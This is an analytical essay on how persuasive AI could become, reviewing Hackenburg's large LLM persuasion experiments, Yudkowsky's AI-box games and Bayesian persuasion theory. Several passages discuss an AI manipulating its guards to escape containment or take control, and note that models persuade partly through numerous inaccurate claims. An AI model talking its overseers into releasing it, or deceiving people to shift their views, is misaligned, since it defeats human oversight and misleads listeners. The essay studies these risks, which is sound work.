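Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in 2020 how an AI might find persuasion strategies that humans haven't. He compares some strategies to complex engines, which work well only after a lot of refinement. A human never has enough data or time to refine them, but an AI might learn from millions of conversations with similar people. In his invented example, raising a certain philosophical argument flusters 90% of a demographic group. If the AI then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them go along with a related argument a week later, compared with 10% normally.

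The volume of data matters because small improvements are hard to detect. Detecting that a new pitch raises a success rate from 10% to 11% takes about 30,000 conversations, by the usual statistical standards. A salesman who talks to ten customers a day would need twelve years. A company whose chatbot holds a million relevant conversations a day would need less than an hour, if it could tell which ones succeeded.

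Kokotajlo doubts that persuasion tools will improve suddenly or massively, and he expects defences to improve too, though he thinks even a small shift in the balance would matter. People learn to recognise tricks, so a strategy that worked in last month's conversations may stop working once everyone has heard of it. He replies that AI can learn faster than past propagandists could, so it isn't clear whether AI or its audience would adapt faster.

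An AI might not need to start out persuasive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats social manipulation as one of several "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to a summary of the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, an AI that was very good at research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. It would still need feedback from real people, but this can be collected in large amounts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they measured the results of nearly 19,000 short conversations for one paper.

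Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of these arguments, doubts that intelligence translates so readily into persuasion. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts his example of Stephen Hawking, who was brilliant but couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. Cats, unlike people, don't understand English, but the example still exposes a weakness in a popular analogy. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) suggests that an intellect as far beyond us as we are beyond lions might outdo the most charming sociopath. But humans dominate lions with fences and rifles, not persuasion.

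Evolution may also have left people closer to the ceiling in persuasion than in chess. But natural selection shaped our appetites too, and food companies still make snacks that people find harder to resist than anything in the wild. Similarly, our ancestors never had to resist a speaker who had learned from a million conversations. Most people can still turn down a snack, though, which suggests that such a speaker could be unusually persuasive and still fall far short of mind control.

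### Talking one's way out of a box

The best-known attempt to test any of this directly used a person in place of an AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI sealed in a computer that could communicate only by text. They said they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper for not letting him out.

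Yudkowsky wrote most of the rules after the second game, the first two having had only a two-hour minimum and a promise of secrecy. Under these rules:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.
- The AI player can lie and can promise anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
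- If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that they have supplied one.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

He played five games, and described the last three in *Shut up and do the impossible!*:

| Game | Gatekeeper | Real money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Let the AI out |
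| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Let the AI out |
| Third | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Let the AI out |
| Fourth and fifth | Two other people | Thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in |

Yudkowsky then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method is that there was no clever trick and he "did it the hard way".

The wins count against the reasoning that people couldn't be persuaded because they can't imagine it happening. McFadzean had said almost exactly that before his game, and another human got him to change his mind, or at least his answer, in an evening. Yudkowsky argues that failing to think of an argument that would convince you only means your own search hasn't found one.

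The games are much weaker evidence of how often such persuasion would work. Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Secrecy makes Yudkowsky's AI-box games even harder to interpret. He kept the transcripts private so that nobody could read one and claim they would never have been persuaded, but this also prevents anyone from ruling out mundane explanations. He might have argued that a win would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, which could sway a sympathetic player without working on a real guard. One gatekeeper who let him out still supported AI boxes where they made sense, so the game didn't convert that gatekeeper to Yudkowsky's view of them.

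Shulman thinks money explains the pattern. He planned to ignore the stakes in his own game because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. Others reply that large bets make the game less realistic, since a gatekeeper with $5,000 at risk has a reason to refuse even if the AI's case for release is excellent. But real guards also have outside reasons to refuse, such as their jobs and the possibility that the AI will kill them.

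The rules also take away some of a real guard's best defences. One commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game that the AI player lost, says they would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and consult other smart people. Yudkowsky's rules let the AI player skip to the end of any such delay, and they bar the gatekeeper from talking to friends. But a real guard would have to hold out for years instead of two hours, against something much cleverer than Yudkowsky.

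Even a low success rate could be disastrous for security. If an AI had an independent 1% chance of persuading each guard it spoke to, it would have a 63% chance of getting out after speaking to a hundred. The natural precaution is to let it speak to very few people.

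## What experiments show about capability and persuasive effect

Researchers can roughly test how persuasion changes as the persuader gets more capable by randomly assigning people to language models of increasing capability. Historical cases don't allow this, because nobody can vary a human persuader's ability in the same way. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, has led three large studies of this kind, covering single written messages, then conversations, and then contests between AI and skilled human persuaders.

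### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, surveyed 25,982 Americans in the spring of 2024. Some gave their opinions without reading anything, and the rest first read a message of around 200 words in favour of one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. People wrote ten of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the other 720. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The makers of the two largest, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, don't publish the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed each had 300 billion. They gave the other 22 models the same training in following instructions, so that differences in persuasiveness would mostly reflect size.

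A message from a model with about 38 billion parameters moved readers by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 2.9 more points. (The paper gives 1.26 points per unit of natural logarithm, and a tenfold increase is 2.3 of those units.) The gain per added parameter therefore shrinks rapidly, since going from 7 to 70 billion adds 63 billion parameters, while going from 70 to 700 billion adds 630 billion for the same gain. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. No model did significantly better than the human messages.

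Whether still larger models would do better depends on which curve you draw through the points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried five, and four of them predicted the existing results about equally well. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which flattens out at the top, and it implies that a model 100 times larger would gain only 1.25 points. A power law, which keeps climbing, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points, and the straight line of 2.9 points per tenfold step implies 5.8. So the claim that single messages are close to a ceiling depends on a fairly small difference in fit. (The flattening curves do better if GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus really have about 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest.)

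In the same study, larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at writing legible messages that stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. The researchers gave each message one mark for each of these three qualities. Models that averaged two marks or less didn't persuade anybody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for these marks, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had full marks, so they had nothing more to gain in this way.

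This explanation is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and some other ability that grows with model size could be responsible. A 200-word message also gives a highly skilled persuader little room to use that skill. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points, but acknowledge that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

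### Conversations, and training a model to persuade

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested both conversation and persuasion training. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its initial training, which depends on both the amount of training text and the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in scale added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Across a more than ten-thousandfold range of scale, they found that a curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. Conversations therefore showed no sign of the flattening that may have occurred with single messages.

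The slope was clearest, at 1.83 points, among models that the researchers had given the same training in ordinary chat. Among models whose final training AI companies had done with their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the newer one, moved people by 8.6 points.

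The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. According to the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no significant difference.

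The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores the first one's replies. This was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. On two open models this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That increase of roughly half is probably the source of the study's headline figure that post-training can raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

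In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small models can become "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small Llama matched the older version of GPT-4o, but the newer version was still more persuasive.

A reward model is a crude version of the simulated listener in Zvi Mowshowitz's argument, and it helped the weaker persuaders most. It added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for models from the leading companies. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve, even a perfect reward model would have to choose from about 1,000 candidates to double the gain it gets from 12.

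Instructions also made a difference. Models that were told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Models were less persuasive when told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, than when given the simple instruction.

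Whether a fact-based prompt makes a model more persuasive may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four newer models and found no overall benefit from such a prompt, though it did help Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive of the four.

Giving the models personal information about the listener increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and by no more than one point under any method. This counts against the idea that AI will persuade people by finding each person's weak spot. But the models had only the kind of information a questionnaire collects, such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their view. A system given ten years of someone's messages might do better.

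To estimate the combined effect of model, prompt and training, the researchers selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive based on those three factors. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the typical condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points.

Training can make models more persuasive, but the gains so far are a few points, and it isn't clear which training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Imitation training increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. However, they measured the benefit of imitation against a model they had just trained on conspiracy websites, so some of the improvement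 may have come from undoing damage from that training.

Neither study shows how persuasive a determined company could make a model. Hackenburg's reward model only chose between replies that the persuader had already written. A company with more data could use such a reward model to retrain the persuader.

### AI against paid experts

The third study compared AI with skilled, motivated human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the four experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political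 topic.

| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants; £24 an hour, the same prizes, and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 |
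| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonuses, a choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | 13.9 |

The figure for AI is an average over the first two experiments, and pooling all three gives about 12.9. Either way, AI beat every group of people. The debaters included four world champions, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Of the listeners who had opposed the policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of people.

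Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their average effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

The study also bears on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's suspicion that extraordinary persuaders don't exist. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual ability, covering 275 people, and none exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points. People within a group differed little, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.7 points.

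Some of that uniformity may come from the method. Most of these people held 8 to 25 conversations each, which is too few to measure anyone precisely, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average. A sample of 275 is also unlikely to include a one-in-a-million talent.

The differences between groups were larger. Coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers, so some mixture of talent, training, preparation and money helps.

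AI's lead may be smaller in other formats. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between an older open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced debaters, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 8 points, and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score.

### What the extra words buy

The AI in the 2026 study wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To remove this advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that delivered text at the debaters' rate. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

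The restricted AI's conversations lasted about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's (6.4 and 6.5), but it wrote about 350 words in total, compared with about 1,900. Writing over five times as much text increased the persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive effect depends mainly on the number of checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with humans, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. In their earlier study of British conversations in 2025, each additional claim was also associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger.

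The number of claims can't fully explain persuasive effect, though. By the study's figures, the coached debaters must have made fewer than five claims per conversation. They were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made 12, so if anything, each of their claims had more effect.

Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. If the last explanation is right, a persuader who understood the listener better could make only that argument, in far fewer words. The small benefit of personal information suggests that current models can't do this.

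The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. Listeners were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, in the study's most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

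The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run that study. Its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the inaccuracy arises because a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, the inaccuracy is a side effect of quantity, and a campaign with a weak case could still be persuasive, since its AI could keep making claims after the good evidence ran out.

In the 2026 study, human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI still outperformed them by 6 points.

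### Donations, and what was left after ten months

Listeners give up nothing when they answer on a rating scale, so the last experiment in the 2026 study used money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Listeners talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

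The AI raised the average gift by about 21p relative to the control group, and the canvassers by about 7p. The AI got more people to give, and got larger gifts from those who did. Listeners also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This is real behaviour, but the stakes were tiny. When the firm raised money for the charity, it collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than giving £36 of your own. The experiment also restricted the canvassers to typing, so they couldn't use their voices or faces.

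In September 2026 the researchers contacted everybody again, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time, after a median of ten months. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

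Even so, the surviving 1.9 points are evidence that some of the persuasion was real. People who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to remember their answers for ten months. These experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would build up a larger lasting effect.

### More volume, or a new channel?

These results may mean that skill per word has levelled off and only more volume increases persuasion. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did exactly as well as a debater with long preparation. This match would be a strange coincidence if AI had a large untapped advantage in choosing its words. The interpretation also fits the flattening curve for single messages, the small effect of personal information and the small benefit of the reward model on leading companies' models.

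If this reading is right, there is probably little room for an AI to become more persuasive in a short text conversation, because people read slowly. At about 240 words a minute, reading the AI's 1,900 words takes eight minutes of a conversation that typically lasts 14. The person also needs time to think and type. An AI could write ten times as much, but hardly anyone would read it.

The other interpretation is that each new channel raises the limit. Researchers who studied only 200-word messages found what looked like a ceiling, but conversations later proved much more persuasive than messages from the same model. Voice, video or a long friendship might raise it further. On this view, the experiments have measured the ceiling of a short chat with a stranger and are weak evidence about the limits of persuasion in general.

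A seven-turn conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, so its persuasive advantage could come from volume. This weakens the evidence that the channel itself matters. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues didn't find a clear advantage for interactive messages over a single generic one, though their studies were smaller.

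Richer channels haven't helped much so far either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI was almost always flattering or accommodating, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. All of these conversations were spoken, so the study did not test whether voice works better than text.

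The volume reading fits the text experiments better, but it depends heavily on one comparison between debaters and general-purpose models. The researchers chose the restricted AI's strategy because it works well at full length, and there might be a better one for short replies. Training a model specifically to persuade in 50 words would be a good test. If it still couldn't beat the debaters, the case for a limit on skill per word would be much stronger. To test the channel reading, researchers would need to switch from text to voice or video while keeping the number of words and minutes the same.

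### Extending the line

The returns to scale give a rough idea of how far ordinary growth in AI could take persuasion. Suppose that current AI moves people by 14 points, and that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59. To reach 50 points, which would take an average listener from 25 to 75 on the scale, would require

$$\frac{50-14}{1.59} \approx 22.6$$

or about 23 tenfold steps. That is a 1 followed by 23 zeros times as much computing power. By rough arithmetic, all the electricity that the world generates in a year, used on Nvidia chips from 2023, would pay for only about five steps beyond the largest model in the 2025 study. Five steps would add 8 points.

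The number of steps depends heavily on the slope. It would take 17 steps at a slope of 2.13 points, the top of the 95% interval, and more than 110 at 0.32 points, the slope found among companies' own models.

Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a 50-point effect would require more than half a million claims in one conversation, which would take about a month of continuous listening at one claim every five seconds.

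The line could greatly underestimate how persuasive AI will become, because it only describes what happens when models get bigger and nothing else changes. The two versions of GPT-4o show that post-training alone can increase persuasive effect more than two tenfold increases in scale. A model might also gain an ability that lets it persuade in a new way, such as remembering a user for years or working out which argument matters to them. The existing data wouldn't reveal such an ability in advance, just as a graph of how well small models persuade wouldn't have predicted when they would start staying on topic.

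The line could also overestimate how persuasive models will become. An audience that already averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 can't move 50 points towards agreement. People may also become more wary as they get used to persuasive AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning gave participants some protection against a model that then tried to change their minds.

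Results from the past year don't settle whether persuasive effects will grow faster or slower as models become more capable. The best combinations in the 2025 study reached 15.9 points, using models from before June of that year. The newer models in the contest with experts averaged 13.9, although the issues and the control group were different. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), released in late November, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved Americans by about 12% of the scale, while weeks of covert hints barely moved them.

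These figures suggest that the persuasive effect of a single conversation hasn't grown much, even though models have become far more capable at other things. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that newer models are more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

Even a 50-point effect might not last. If listeners kept 14% of it, as they did in the study with experts, about 7 points would remain after ten months.

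## Prior beliefs as a limit on what words can do

Experiments can measure only the persuaders that exist, so they can't rule out a far better one. But economists have proved that there is a ceiling no persuader could exceed with one kind of listener, who starts with a prior (a definite estimate of how likely a claim is) and revises it exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Real people aren't like this, but the proof is still useful because anyone who expects a persuader to exceed the ceiling has to say which of the proof's assumptions real listeners violate.

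### How much evidence a doubtful claim needs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief. It's easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999, and 90% becomes 9 to 1. For a claim $C$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

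The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a shop owner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her business partner is stealing from her. To become 90% sure, she needs evidence that is about 9,000 times more likely if he is stealing than if he isn't (9 × 999 = 8,991). If an acquaintance would accuse 90% of thieves and 1% of honest partners, an accusation is 90 times more likely if he is stealing, and it should raise her estimate to only about 8%.

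Eloquence is weak evidence by this standard, and it gets weaker as the speaker gets more skilled. If a superintelligence could argue just as movingly that the partner was honest, its speech has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should ignore it. She should count only evidence the superintelligence would have struggled to produce if the claim were false, such as bank records she can check herself.

### The prosecutor and the judge

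A persuader can still gain something by choosing which evidence the listener gets. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

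The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but convicting is still barely reasonable in each case.

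No prosecutor can beat 60%, however clever. A rational listener's belief after the evidence must, on average, equal her belief before it. (If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident already.) Call her prior $p$, the belief at which she would act $t$, and the chance that the evidence takes her to $t$ or above $q$. Her final belief is at least $t$ in those cases and at least zero in the others, so it averages at least $q \times t$. That average has to equal $p$, so

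$$q \le \frac{p}{t}$$

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. For a listener who thinks a claim is 1% likely and won't act on it until she is at least 90% sure, it gives 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%. Telling her the whole truth would persuade her 1% of the time, so even a perfect persuader would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

| Prior | Belief needed to act | Most a persuader can succeed overall | Most a persuader can succeed when the claim is false |
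|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Raising a listener's belief in a claim from 1% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 891. Even if a persuader succeeded every time the claim was true, it could succeed at most once in 891 times when the claim was false, since succeeding more often would push the ratio below 891. Nobody could therefore have mind control over a listener who updates this way.

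How much confidence a listener needs depends on the stakes. Someone who would lose nine times as much by acting wrongly as they would gain by acting rightly should be at least 90% confident before acting. A guard deciding whether to release a dangerous AI should be much more confident than that. So the ceiling on persuasion is low for drastic requests like the one Bryan Caplan had in mind, and much higher for low-stakes requests such as signing a petition.

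More time wouldn't raise the ceiling. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that with a rational listener, a persuader could replace any series of messages with a single one that had the same results. Knowing more about the listener has limits too. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, considers a persuader who can see exactly what each listener already knows and tailor every message to it. Even this persuader can't make listeners forget what they know, so if a buyer knows that a painting is worth at most 100, no further evidence can lead her to expect it to be worth 120.

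*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that listening can't leave a rational listener worse off on average, because she can always ignore the message. For example, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 whether she acquits everyone or follows the prosecutor's investigation.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits only averages, so one person's belief about a single question can still change a great deal. The judge in the example convicts every guilty defendant. Similarly, if a listener gives each of 100 surprising claims a 1% chance and one of them is true, a persuader with good enough evidence can make her certain of the true one.

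The average is also based on the listener's own expectations. If her priors are badly wrong and 30 of the 100 claims are true, a well-informed persuader could convince her of all 30. A superintelligence that knew many surprising truths could therefore change a rational person's mind repeatedly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also make strong assumptions. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, updates correctly, and always wants a just verdict. They rule out payments as well.

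The assumption about wants matters because persuasion includes changing what people want. Suppose a guard would release an AI only if he were 99% sure it was safe. After months of friendly conversation, he cares about the AI and would release it if he were only 50% sure. If his prior that it is safe is 10%, the AI's maximum chance of success has risen from about 10% to 20%, although his belief about its safety hasn't changed.

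### Claims that nobody can check

The prosecutor has to report his results honestly. Most persuaders can lie, but lying doesn't help them against a rational listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains at least as much in their set-up as under any other rules of communication, including rules that permit lying.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk" shows how much worse a liar may do. In cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it. Suppose a garage knows how much work a car needs on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and always wants to do 10 points more than the owner would choose. If the owner believed exact figures, the garage would add 10 to each, so she can't believe them.

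The owner can still trust a vaguer message. The garage says "minor" when the true figure is below 30 and "major" when it is above, and the owner authorises 15 or 65 points of work, the middle of each range. When the true figure is exactly 30, the garage would like to do 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. Below 30 it prefers the smaller job and above 30 the larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted 25 extra points instead of 10, it would have a reason to lie even with this vaguer message, and the owner should ignore everything it said.

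When listeners can't check a speaker's claims, the speaker's conflict of interest limits how far he can persuade them, however eloquent he is. A prosecutor who wants to convict everyone and can't prove anything will convict nobody, because he would say "guilty" in every case and the judge learns nothing from hearing it. Similarly, an AI that would ask for release whether or not it was dangerous couldn't talk a rational guard into releasing it with claims the guard had no way to check.

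Real listeners seem to be much more trusting than this. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, unchecked and often false claims still persuaded people.

### Persuaders who explain what the facts mean

The judge in the prosecutor example already knows how to interpret the evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who tells the listener what the known facts mean without adding new ones.

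The main example in "Using Models to Persuade" is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that the chance of success was the same for all five, and who started out considering every value equally likely, would give the next startup a 57% chance. A persuader tells him that things have changed and only the last three count, which raises his estimate to 80%. The investor accepts this explanation because it fits the record better, giving the exact sequence an 8.3% chance of occurring, compared with 1.7% under his own. If he were willing to consider any explanation at all, the persuader could raise his estimate to 99%.

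This breaks the averaging rule, because the persuader chooses the story after seeing the facts. Suppose an investor believes that 20% of funds are good, and that a good fund has high returns in 75% of years and a bad one in 25%. After a year of high returns, he would put the chance that the fund is good at 43% on his own, and a broker with the right story could raise that to 57%. After a year of low returns, his own estimate would be 8%, and the broker could raise it to 31%. With the broker's stories, his estimate ends up above 20% whatever the returns, and it averages 40%, twice his prior.

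The listener's belief in any possibility still can't exceed his prior divided by the probability that his own reading gave to the facts. The investor thought 20% of funds were good, and his reading gave high returns a 35% chance, so no story could raise his belief that the fund was good above 57% (0.2 / 0.35). A story that treats ordinary facts as proof of something rare would imply that those facts were rare too, so it fits them badly and he rejects it. If he thought only 10% of funds were good, the limit after high returns would be 33%, and no story could persuade him to invest if he needed to be at least 50% sure.

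This limit is weaker when the facts are ambiguous. The five startups' results had a 1 in 60 chance under the investor's reading, so a story about them could multiply a prior by up to 60. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that additional data gives the persuader more freedom when it is open to interpretation, and takes freedom away when it has only one possible reading. An AI that could draw on years of someone's private messages would have many ambiguous events to reinterpret. This looks like one of the more realistic ways for a very capable persuader to exceed the prosecutor's bound.

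Some later work also suggests limits on this power. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that finding a selection of facts, or an interpretation of them, that will persuade someone is NP-complete. Roughly, checking whether a given selection works is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. However, this result concerns the hardest cases, and in an ordinary case a persuader may need only a fairly good selection. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes several newer models in which a persuader can propose only stories that fit the evidence. It also cites experiments in which giving people a story changed their beliefs.

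Competition may be a stronger limit. When several persuaders offer stories about the same facts, listeners adopt the one that fits best, and the best-fitting stories make the facts look like what anyone should have expected. Expected facts give listeners no reason to change their minds, so they tend to end up near their priors. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume a rather helpless listener, who never invents a story of his own and doesn't discount stories from people with something to sell. They cite evidence that people do underreact to a persuader's incentives, but most people have some suspicion of a broker.

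### Hidden selection and coordinated sources

A persuader can do better still if the listener doesn't know how he selected the evidence. Suppose a forensic test incriminates 60% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones, so each incriminating result multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5. A judge who starts with a 1 in 1,000 belief in guilt needs 23 such results to pass 90%. A prosecutor who runs 60 independent tests on an innocent man will get about 24. If he hides the other 36 results and the judge assumes she has seen everything, she will convict, and he could use this method against almost any innocent person.

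Real people don't take evidence at face value to this extent. The AI in the contest with expert persuaders made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If listeners had treated each claim as one of these test results, their odds would have gone up more than a millionfold, but their agreement rose by only about 14 points. (Agreement with a policy isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose.)

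Coordinated sources can mislead even a listener who knows exactly how reliable each one is. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that if the listener wrongly treats the sources as independent, a persuader with enough of them can make her believe almost anything, whatever the truth is.

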